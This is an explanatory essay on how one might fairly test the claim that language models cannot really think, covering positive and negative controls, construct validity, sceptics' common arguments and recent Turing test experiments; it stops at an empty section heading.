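# Testing the claim that AI cannot really think with one procedure for humans, rocks and language models

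## The claim, the three test subjects and what a fair test needs

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether machines can think. Most people still know the question in the form that the British mathematician Alan Turing gave it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). For decades it concerned machines that nobody had built, until large language models were developed. These are computer programs that answer questions and write at length in ordinary language, and ChatGPT is the best known. People disagree about whether anything that happens inside them counts as thinking.

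A common view is that language models only appear to think. The editor introducing Neuburger's blog essay *Do AI Models Think?* (2025) writes of "faking thinking", and Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, blames gullibility for the claim that language models think like humans. The experts in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) hold the milder view that AI does not yet think like humans, which allows that it may think in some other way.

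Suppose a man tells a colleague that a language model cannot really think, since all it does is put likely words one after another. She asks him for a test that would show this, something he could do to the model that would give a result he could write down. She adds that he must be able to run the same test, step for step, on a human being and on a rock. He can hardly refuse, because he believes that people think and rocks do not, so by his own standards a test that got either wrong would be a bad test. The condition also rules out the answer "It cannot think, because it is a computer program," which restates the conclusion without reporting a test result.

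### Two controls and an open case

Laboratories check a new test on samples whose status they already know. Before anyone relies on a pregnancy test, the maker tries it on a sample that contains the hormone and on one that does not. A sound test must pass the first sample, called the positive control, and fail the second, called the negative control. In a test for thinking, an ordinary adult serves as the positive control and a rock as the negative one. This assumes that other people think, despite the philosophical problem of other minds. Nobody has settled whether the language model does.

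A test can go wrong in two directions, and each control exposes one of them.

| | Result: "thinks" | Result: "does not think" |
|---|---|---|
| **The subject does think** | Correct. The human belongs here. | The test is too strict. Trying it on a human can expose the error. |
| **The subject does not think** | The test is too lax. Trying it on a rock can expose the error. | Correct. The rock belongs here. |

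A test that demands the product of two ten-digit numbers within a second is too strict, because nearly all adults can think but would fail it. Tests in real use have also been too strict. In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) describe the Loebner competition, a contest for conversational programs in which judges mistook a human for a machine because the person wrote long, well-composed, informative paragraphs. A test that counts anything that responds to its surroundings as thinking is too lax, because a rock would pass by warming in the sun or rolling when pushed.

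A rock is an undemanding control for written tests because it gives no answers and so fails them all. It is more useful for tests that examine a subject's internal processes, because it is harder than it sounds to explain why the jostling of a rock's atoms is not a computation.

A test must get both controls right, but that isn't enough to show that it tests for thinking. A test with two possible results, run on three subjects, can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The controls rule out six of these, and the remaining two differ only on the language model, which is the only subject the colleagues were arguing about. It is easy to find tests that give either result. If the test is whether the subject can give a grammatical English answer to an English question, the human and the model pass and the rock fails. If the test is whether the subject has a heartbeat, only the human passes. The heartbeat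 test gets both controls right even though it has nothing to do with thinking. So besides the controls, he needs some reason to believe that his test picks out thinking rather than one of the many other things that people have and rocks lack.

The human control also cannot detect a bias toward human ways of thinking. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. A test built around human thinking would wrongly fail that machine, and testing more humans would not reveal the fault because they would all pass. Turing considered this a very strong objection to his own proposal, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did well on his test anyway.

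### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how it works in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The program first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts each list to reflect the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bat" may shift away from the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs again until the answer is complete. During training, the makers give the network enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and an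 automatic procedure changes the adjustable numbers to improve the predictions. Further training teaches the network to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, and many recent models also learn to write out "reasoning" before they reply. The network runs inside ordinary software that composes its input, tracks the progress of a task and calls outside tools. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness. People who argue about whether ChatGPT thinks are arguing about the whole system, because that is all they have used.

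Some people argue that a language model cannot be thinking because it merely predicts the next token. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training objective does not imply simple processing. Evolution selects for little beyond survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The analogy is enough to refute this argument, but it does not show that a language model thinks, so the colleagues still need their test.

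### Thinking, understanding, intelligence and consciousness

They also need to know what the test is for. Keller and Eisenmann note that thinking, understanding and consciousness have no rigorous definitions that everyone accepts. Ordinary usage still distinguishes these words from one another, and from intelligence, well enough for now.

Intelligence concerns how well a subject copes with problems. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes it as having many aspects, including learning, planning, abstraction and efficient use of resources, each of which comes in degrees. This partly explains how Geoffrey Hinton can call today's language models intelligent while Yann LeCun, an equally eminent computer scientist, ranks current systems below a house cat. On Nguyen's reading, they are considering different aspects of intelligence.

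We always understand something in particular, such as a sentence, a joke or the gears of a bicycle. Keller and Eisenmann borrow a distinction between ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding from Chen and colleagues (2026). On an ability-based account, a machine understands if it behaves satisfactorily and succeeds at the relevant tasks. A model-based account also requires it to contain a satisfactory internal representation of what it is dealing with, so a machine can qualify on the first account but not the second. The Harvard Gazette revives an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows why someone might want more than the right output. An ant crawling over sand leaves a track that happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of him, because it knows nothing about Churchill or lines.

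Thinking is something a subject does over time, such as working out a sum or weighing up a choice. A subject can think badly, so a wrong answer does not show that it wasn't thinking. Philosophers disagree about how much rationality thinking requires. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued on grounds of rationality that language models do not think. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) rejects their argument and adds that it leaves open a purely associative kind of thinking, in which one idea calls up the next without being a reason for it. The paper suggests that if language models think at all, they probably think in this way.

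Consciousness means having experiences, such as the feeling of pain or the taste of coffee. Thinking and consciousness each seem able to occur without the other. People find that the answer to a problem comes to them after they have stopped attending to it, and someone dazed with pain is conscious but hardly thinking.

The claim that AI "cannot really think" is usually about thinking or understanding. The word "really" indicates this, because the speaker accepts that the answer is fluent but denies that the right sort of thing lies behind it. Sometimes, when pressed, the speaker means consciousness, which requires a different test, if there is one.

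All this may come in degrees. Nguyen warns against treating understanding as all-or-nothing, as do Keller and Eisenmann. Nguyen also points out that AI systems can be uneven, solving research-level problems in mathematics yet sometimes claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Because the table above allows only a yes or a no, a test that yields a score needs a cut-off, and moving the cut-off can reverse the verdict on the model without changing the verdict on the human or the rock.

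### Operational definitions and construct validity

Turing considered defining these loose words but decided against it. He thought a definition based on normal use would turn "Can machines think?" into a matter for a Gallup poll, which was absurd. Instead, he asked whether a machine could do well in a game in which an interrogator tries, by typed questions, to tell it from a person. He believed the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he knew he could not drop it entirely, because people would disagree about whether the substitution was fair and their views had to be heard. He also expected, too optimistically, that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking and nobody would object.

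Turing called his game a criterion for thinking, though many readers have taken it for a definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that he never made success in the game logically sufficient for thought. Sugawara and Tsugita read the game as aiming at a sufficient condition, but they too conclude that such a test provides inductive evidence about a subject, whether strong or weak, and doesn't settle what "thinking" means.

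Those readers had in mind an operational definition, which fixes a term by a procedure that anyone can carry out and the result that counts. The idea comes from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Percy Bridgman of Harvard produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had no existing way to measure them. In 1927 he drew a radical conclusion, that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. His main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back. Bridgman considered these two separate concepts, and thought using one word for both was justified only because the two operations gave the same numbers wherever both could be performed. Psychologists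 took up the idea with enthusiasm. Edward Tolman, for example, measured a rat's hunger by the time since it last ate.

Bridgman insisted that a concept does not automatically extend beyond the domain in which people first learned to apply it. His caution is relevant to language models because most of the reasoning and comprehension tests now used on them derive from tests for people.

His theory of meaning fared worse, because if the measurement defines the concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the measurement is any good. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes the Winograd Schema Challenge of 2011. A tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the subject must decide what "it" refers to when the owner has to get it removed, and again when the owner has to get it repaired. Suppose thinking were defined as getting nine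 out of ten such items right. A program that reached that score by exploiting a quirk in the wording would then think by definition, and anyone who objected would be misusing the word. But the objection is a good one, so "thinking" must mean more than the score. Bridgman later conceded that his equation of meaning with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Psychologists went on using operational definitions as provisional tools.

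Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to keep a test procedure without equating the concept with the procedure. Someone who studies hunger as a bodily need will not accept hours without food as the same thing, because that measure leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Hunger here is a construct, an attribute that the investigator postulates and expects to see reflected in test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. One is whether groups that ought to differ do differ. If a scale of attitudes to the church gave churchgoers and non-churchgoers the same scores, its validity would be in serious doubt, even though going to church is not the same as having the attitude. In a test for thinking, the human and the rock are the groups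 that ought to differ. Giving them the same score would count heavily against the test, but giving them different scores would not prove that it measures thinking, because the two also differ in other ways.

Investigators must also rule out rival explanations. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a test predicts how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores are unrelated to vocational aims, ambition becomes the less likely explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another to some degree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

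The history of the thermometer, which Cronbach and Meehl also discuss, is somewhat encouraging. People first had reason to trust a column of mercury because its height roughly matched how hot things felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, the kinetic theory of heat explained why, and we now trust the thermometer over touch when the two disagree. A test for thinking might develop the same way, starting from common sense about people and rocks and eventually letting us correct common sense about harder cases. But no theory of thinking is yet as widely accepted as the kinetic theory.

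Evidence that a test works on people does not by itself show that it works on anything else. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) regards construct validity as key for abstract abilities such as "reasoning", and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) observes that researchers took the language of capabilities from the way people describe one another. Keller and Eisenmann review a case that shows what can go wrong. Psychologists use stories to test whether a child can keep track of other people's beliefs. In one such story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the subject must say what the finder believes is inside. Ullman (2023) tried such stories on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and then changed them, for example by making the bag transparent. The model got the original right but often failed the altered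 version, in which the finder can see the popcorn. An adult has no trouble with either story and a rock answers neither, so the controls cannot show which version is the better test. Ullman concluded that the models of the day probably had no grasp of other minds. Pi and colleagues (2025) then found that many of these errors went away once the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies, which suggests that the model had more trouble understanding transparent bags than understanding beliefs. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and its successors may well handle both stories, but four decades of use with children had not established what such stories measure in a language model.

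## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

The man who told his colleague that a language model cannot really think has not yet said what he means. People use those words for at least five different claims and often switch between them during an argument. Evidence against one claim may not count against the others, so he should pick one before anybody runs a test.

### Five meanings of "cannot really think"

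Someone who says AI cannot really think may mean that the model will fail at certain tasks. This is the easiest version of the claim to test. They name the tasks, and if the model does them about as well as an adult, they were wrong. Failure alone would not show that the model does not think. Keller and Eisenmann mention Shojaee and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that "reasoning" models do not think because they failed scaled-up versions of logic puzzles. People also fail these puzzles when they are large enough, and the conclusion follows only if thinking is all-or-nothing, so that any marked gap between a model and a person proves that the model does not think.

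He may mean that the model gets the right answers by the wrong process, like a pupil who has copied them. More right answers will not refute this, because he already accepts that the model gets them right. Evidence about what happens inside the model could refute it, but only if he says which process he would accept and people turn out to use it.

He may mean that the model lacks something checkable, such as a body or the ability to go on learning. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) counts both among the real differences between people and current models, whose adjustable numbers stay fixed while people use them. Few people dispute these differences, but they disagree about whether thinking requires what the model lacks. Cases of people who lack the same thing can help settle that. In the blog essay *If AI isn’t “thinking,” neither is your little brother*, the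 student jacktlab brings up severe anterograde amnesia, which prevents a person from forming new lasting memories. If a child with this condition can still think, then thinking does not require lasting learning, and a model's lack of it does not show that the model cannot think. It is harder to test whether thinking requires a body, because there are no known cases of people who never had one.

He may mean that the model lacks something that makes no observable difference. Two systems could then match in every answer and every internal measurement while only one of them was thinking. No observation could support or refute this claim. He also could not use his colleague as a positive control, because he cannot show that his colleague has what the model supposedly lacks.

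Or he may mean that the word "think" applies only to living things. Facts about how people use the word could refute that claim, but nothing a model does could. Usage may also change, as Turing expected it to. But cabbages are alive too, so he still needs a way to tell which living things think, and his colleague will want to know why she can't try it on the model.

Evidence can count against the claim that AI cannot think if the claim is about a task, a process or a missing part, but not if it is about a hidden ingredient. If the claim is about the word "think", evidence can only show that it is wrong about what the word means. The claim stops being testable when someone names a task, sees the model do it, and then says that thinking requires an ingredient no task could reveal.

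### Gilestro's tests and constraints

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro (2026), a neuroscientist at Imperial College London whose laboratory studies insect cognition, proposes a way to catch people doing this. In the trap he describes, someone is already sure that a certain kind of thing cannot have a certain ability. When the thing behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, they reclassify the behaviour as imitation and keep their conviction. Each step can be reasonable on its own, and imitation does happen. The mistake is to reclassify behaviour in a way that would work equally well on any evidence.

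Gilestro offers seven tests for it, in two tiers.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| *Structural tests* | | |
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No result could, or he rejects each criterion once a machine meets it. |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality unobservable? | The outputs match a thinker's, but he denies the "essence". |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what kind of thing this is? | He would reach it whatever the evidence. |
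| *Symptomatic tests* | | |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | He holds AI and living things to different standards. |
| Goalpost | Did the criterion change after something met it? | He dismisses a benchmark that he used to accept. |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works rather than to what it does? | He discounts the performance because of the process behind it. |
| Contamination | Do you count learning against it? | Training data disqualify a model, but schooling does not disqualify a person. |

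One failure on a structural test is enough for the diagnosis. An objection that fails a symptomatic test may still be sound, since some benchmarks should be dropped and some training data do contain the answers. Gilestro counts such objections against a sceptic only when the sceptic makes them wholesale. However, a person can fail a structural test without having made a mistake. Someone who openly reserves "think" for living things fails the test of ontological precedence at once, but only because he is not making a prediction.

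Gilestro condenses the structural tests into a single challenge. Suppose language models keep improving as they have for the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts on unfamiliar problems. At what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The sceptic's answer must be operational, so that someone could run the test and measure the outcome. It must be consistent, so that a human or an animal that met the same criterion would get the same credit. He must also specify the criterion in advance and promise to change his verdict if the model meets it. The man's colleague can check for consistency by taking the test herself, since she will fail if he sets the bar above what people can do.

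Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished neoclassical verse by her early teens. In 1772 the city's printers refused her poems because they did not believe that an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Evidence could bear on the printers' doubt, because it was about who wrote the poems. Thomas Jefferson later made a different kind of objection, writing that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley, but "it could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He also says that Jefferson did not fault the workmanship, which is hard to reconcile with Jefferson's remark that the poems were "below the dignity of criticism".

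Gilestro compares only the form of an error, and he calls the wrongs done to enslaved Africans incommensurable with anything at issue in debates about language models. He also does not rest his case against AI sceptics on this comparison. Wheatley really was a poet, but that is not evidence for or against the claim that a language model thinks.

### Three common sentences

"It only predicts the next word" is operational and near enough true as a description of the network, but we cannot infer from it what the model will be unable to do. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that the description fits every output equally well, much as "matter in motion" fits everything that people do. They add that predicting the next word includes many tasks that look like reasoning. Continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example,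 is a problem in logic. That example is famous enough to know by heart, but others are not, and we cannot tell from the training objective alone whether a model has learned to reason from them.

Consistency is a further problem. jacktlab remarks that one could as easily call a human "a system of probabilistic muscle movements through neural action potentials". A reader of the essay objected that this is false of people because they weigh reasons, which he said he knew by introspection. He may weigh reasons, but he can use introspection only on himself. A better reply is that signalling is what the parts of a person do, whereas the model does nothing but predict words. This is true of the bare network but not of the systems built around it. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while models without such tools scored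 between 0.00 and 0.44. The network was still predicting tokens, so describing it that way does not establish what the whole system can do, let alone whether it thinks.

To make a prediction, the man has to add something to his claim. He might say that the model has learned only which words go together, so it will go wrong when familiar wording suggests one answer but the facts support another. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Goodside reported in 2024 that language models still gave this answer to versions in which the mother had died or the surgeon was a man. People make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. So the man should write down how much worse than people the model must do for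 him to be right, then give newly altered riddles to both people and a current model. If the model does no worse, he gives up the claim. His prediction would then meet all three constraints, but as Grzankowski and colleagues observe, predictions like it come from the hypothesis of shallow pattern matching. Next-word prediction is compatible with both that hypothesis and its opposite, so his original sentence does not support the prediction.

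"It only repeats its training data" is easy to test if it means copying, because one can check whether an output matches a passage in the data. Models do reproduce some passages, but Lin holds that most output recombines patterns from many sources. Llama 3.1 70B is also too small to have kept all its training text word for word. The model, which anyone can download, takes up about 140 gigabytes, while Gilestro conservatively puts its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. It must have compressed the text, but as Gilestro says, file-compression programs also do that without understanding anything.

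More often the sentence means that the model has seen similar problems before. This is always worth checking, but the check depends on how different a problem must be to count as new. Changing the names in a story about a false belief hardly makes the story new, while changing the plot might. Grzankowski and colleagues know of no clear threshold and think the sceptic should supply one. The sceptic must then apply the same threshold to people, who also learn mathematics from worked examples.

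The best material for such a test is a problem that someone composed for the purpose or that nobody had solved. Gilestro describes how Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems. It produced apparently new solutions to five of them. Mathematicians verified these solutions, and the investigators searched the system's written reasoning for signs that it had drawn on published ones. Five out of 700 is a low rate, but it is enough to count against a prediction that a model could never solve an unsolved problem. Someone who had made that prediction could still insist that the training data must have contained something similar, which is hard to check because companies keep their data secret. But if they would say this whatever anyone found, no evidence could count against their claim.

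The claim "It has no real understanding" fails the first constraint as it stands. Gilestro gives "genuine understanding" as an example of what an operational criterion may not contain. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott argues that if people treat the claim as an axiom, any comprehension test that a model passes must be a bad test, which might oblige us to throw out tests that we now accept for people.

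So the man has to say what real understanding includes, and Trott collects several candidates. The psychologist Gary Marcus stresses compositionality, the ability to build expressions out of parts and take them apart. Others ask for a situation model, an inner representation of the situation a text describes. Still others ask for grounding, a connection between words and something other than words. Van Duijn and colleagues explain the need for grounding with Stevan Harnad's comparison to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

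Suppose he chooses the situation model as his criterion. He might then predict that a network trained only on the moves of a board game will not track the board. Li and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on Othello and recovered the state of the board from its internal activity. If he had committed himself beforehand, he would have to concede the point, at least for Othello. He might answer that the network tracks the board only because this helps it predict moves, and that this is not yet understanding. Gilestro considers that a fair reading, but the man has then given up his criterion. He must give his colleague another, because if "real" means whatever the model has not yet been shown to have, his sentence remains a stipulation.

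A sceptic who says that understanding requires grounding makes a claim that is easier to test, because we can check whether a system has cameras or learned from text alone. We can check this even if, as Trott allows, a grounded and an ungrounded system might behave exactly alike because grounding may be a feature of design. The sceptic must still say exactly what would count as grounding and why understanding requires it.

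### Fragile behaviour and training history

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two common arguments against crediting language models with minds. One is based on their fragile behaviour. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's, her tutor will suspect that she has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that solves a puzzle and then fails a slight variation gives us a reason to doubt that it has the ability the puzzle tests.

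They accept this reasoning as an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation of the failure can defeat it. Early models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A network may receive that word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the failure is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People fail in systematic ways too. After studying a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", they often confidently remember "sleep", which was not on it, but we don't conclude from this that they have no memory.

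The verdict also depends on how much we include in the definition of the ability. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If we count that discomfort as part of belief, a model that feels none has no beliefs. But even a crude chatbot has beliefs if we require only simple assertions.

If we excuse every failure as a slip, the claim that models think becomes as hard to refute as the claim that they do not, so we need to test the excuse too. For example, if tokens cause the strawberry mistake, a model should count correctly when it receives the letters one at a time. Pi and colleagues ran this kind of check when they spelled out what a transparent bag implies.

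The other argument starts from how the model was trained. One version holds that a model says it is in pain because it learned from texts in which people say so, so we don't need actual pain to explain the words. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the explanation from training competes with the mental one and is better. They find it plausible that the two compete in the case of conscious experience, but they see less conflict in the case of reasoning. We can explain why a woman took her umbrella by her reasons or by the activity of her neurons, and a model might likewise have learned to reason while learning to predict.

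Another form of the argument holds that a system with the wrong history cannot have a mind. Bender and colleagues (2021) claimed that a language model's text is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a network may learn to represent people's intentions from text or from later training on human ratings, and that nobody can yet say with confidence which histories a mind requires.

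They conclude that neither argument is decisive. They would allow people to credit language models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but they urge more caution about consciousness. They admit that the undemanding accounts may be false or incomplete as accounts of human belief. They also start from people's readiness to talk about models as if they had minds, and treat that way of talking as a default that sceptics must overturn. A sceptic may reasonably ask why sceptics should bear the burden of proof.

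### What the sceptic can say in reply

A property can be real even if nobody has a decisive test for it. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes a realist view on which intelligence is a fixed property that benchmarks only approximate, though the paper questions whether intelligence is a single stable capacity. Bridgman tried to equate each concept with a way of measuring it, but this failed, and the sceptic need not repeat the attempt. Gilestro accepts this. Nobody observes electrons or dark matter directly, yet each has effects beyond the one that physicists first invoked it to explain. So the sceptic doesn't need a decisive test, as long as he can name some observation that would make him more or less confident in his claim.

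He may also treat the model differently from a person without being inconsistent, just as a teacher may set a different exam for a pupil known to have seen the paper. Gilestro grants that a system's origin is evidence, but questions how much it should count once there is plenty of evidence about the system's behaviour and inner workings. He imagines the same language model being found in an extraterrestrial probe, with no record of how it was built, and expects that many readers would then be more willing to call it intelligent.

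A sceptic can also defend his definition. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that AI is "agency without intelligence", meaning that it gets things done without being intelligent. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models work only on the form of texts, so they lack intelligence however well they perform. Gilestro objects that once we grant the premises, no performance can count against this conclusion. He also notes that Floridi cited failures at simple mathematics in 2023, and that Floridi did not change his verdict when models overcame several of the weaknesses he had listed.

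But an argument is not flawed because its conclusion follows from its premises. Floridi's premise about intelligence is a definition, and he could defend it by saying that it stops us from assuming that whatever acts effectively also understands what it is doing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on claims about artificial general intelligence, proposes to judge definitions by their purpose. If the purpose is to settle disputes, independent evaluators must be able to apply the definition, and parties with a stake in the verdict must not be able to manipulate it. Floridi's other premise is the weak point by this standard. It describes how models work, so it needs evidence, and Gilestro offers to withdraw his charge if someone says what finding would show a model engaging with meaning. Gilestro's own definition of intelligence, flexible success at goals across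 many environments, is also a choice and is more favorable to machines, though he does not claim that it captures every legitimate use of the word.

Another complaint is that skeptics move the goalposts. Computer scientists use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting a feat as intelligent once a machine can do it. Larry Tesler put it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Gilestro's examples are chess, which stopped counting after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go, which stopped counting after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) adds translation and conversation, but also mentions a kinder explanation, that we revise our tests as we learn more about what intelligence is. Someone may have sincerely believed that only a thinker could play championship chess, then learned from Deep Blue that this was wrong. And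 the people who dismissed chess were not always the people who had proposed it, so some of them can't be accused of changing their test.

A good revision comes with a reason that others can check. Trott recalls that BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of natural language inference, the task of judging what follows from a given sentence. Researchers found that certain words in the questions gave away the answers, and when they removed those words, BERT's score fell to chance. This flaw justified changing the test, and would have justified it equally if people had been using the same clues. So the man may withdraw a test after the model passes it, provided he can show the flaw and also withdraws the credit people earned by passing.

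Sceptics also have their own complaint about loose language. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that AI researchers use words such as "reasoning" in a narrow technical sense, let the public hear the everyday one, and retreat to the technical sense when anyone objects. They call this "glosslighting". One of their examples is Wei and colleagues' well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is really reasoning, but claim in their title that the method "elicits reasoning". The man's colleague should therefore accept the same three constraints. If she believes the model does think, she should write down beforehand what result would make her say it does not.

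## Judging by conversation, and the lookup-table objection

The man and his colleague could start by talking to their subjects. People often find out whether someone has understood a lecture or a joke by asking about it, and Turing's test relies on the same habit.

### The rules of the imitation game

Turing adapted his test from a party game. A man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another, who must decide which of them is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator types to a human and a machine at the same time, both claim to be the human, and the interrogator must decide which one is.

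The interrogator can ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. The witness answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that added instantly and never made a mistake would be easy to identify.

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this forecast as the passing threshold, so a machine must fool interrogators about 30 percent of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that Turing set no strict number. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, use a harder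 standard. A machine passes only if interrogators do no better than chance, which means they mistake it for the human about half the time.

The colleagues would run this test by putting each of the three subjects in the machine's seat, opposite an ordinary person. If another person sits there, the two seats are alike, and each will win about 50 percent of the time over many games. A rock sends no messages, so the interrogator would see answers on only one side of the screen and would nearly always choose that side. Occasionally someone might think the silent witness was a person who had wandered off, so the rules should say that a witness who never replies loses. The rock then scores zero, and the test gives the correct result for both controls.

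A more useful control here is a program that replies but that hardly anyone believes is thinking.

### ELIZA and the language models

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, is such a program. It looks for certain words in a message and answers by rule. If someone mentions a brother, for example, it may ask about their family. Jones and Bergen included it to check that their interrogators were paying attention. If they could not tell even ELIZA from a person, a 50 percent score for a better machine would show only that they were guessing.

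The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a research recruitment website. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, five minutes, and a limit of 300 characters per message. The median game had eight messages. The language models were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta.

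GPT-4.5 and Llama each played under two sets of instructions. One told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background such as recent news. The other also gave it a persona, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o played only without the persona. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine as the human this often:

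| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so they were not just guessing. They picked the real person over GPT-4.5 with its persona only 27 percent of the time. The 30 percent pass mark that some readers take from Turing looks too low here, since ELIZA came within three points of it on Prolific.

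GPT-4o and ELIZA, at the bottom of the table, have about equal scores, although GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a proof and ELIZA can do neither. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use this game as a test for thinking. The persona is another problem, because the same GPT-4.5 network scored 36 percent without it and 73 percent with it. It is hard to believe that a few lines about slang and shyness made the network start to think. They changed its performance in the game but presumably left its other abilities much as they were.

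Jones and Bergen reply that this does not invalidate the pass, because every program needs instructions, and a model without any would lose at once by admitting that it is an AI. That is a good reason to say that the models with personas passed, and also a reason not to conclude anything about thinking when a model fails because it plays the game badly.

Interrogators might have caught the machines if they had had more than five minutes. In a later experiment, Jones and Bergen extended the games to fifteen minutes, with 205 new Prolific participants and a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and Llama 56 percent, while ELIZA fell to 17 percent. The extra time helped interrogators against ELIZA, but the language models still won most of their games.

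Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English because much less Finnish text is available for training and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They said beforehand that judges would identify the machine. They also let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona, so that nobody could credit its performance to a researcher's skill. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

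This meets their criterion for a pass, but 36 verdicts are few. The judges scored 0.03 on their scale, where 0 means chance and 1 means that every judge is right. The spread of the verdicts gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right roughly twice as often as they were wrong. The experiment also didn't include a simple chatbot such as ELIZA to test what these judges could detect. The result is good evidence that the model was hard to spot in Finnish, but weaker evidence that nobody could spot it.

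Other trials have had the opposite result. Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-party tests in which people identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including image captions, word association and conversation. They ran 72,191 tests and found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing.

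### What the judges went by

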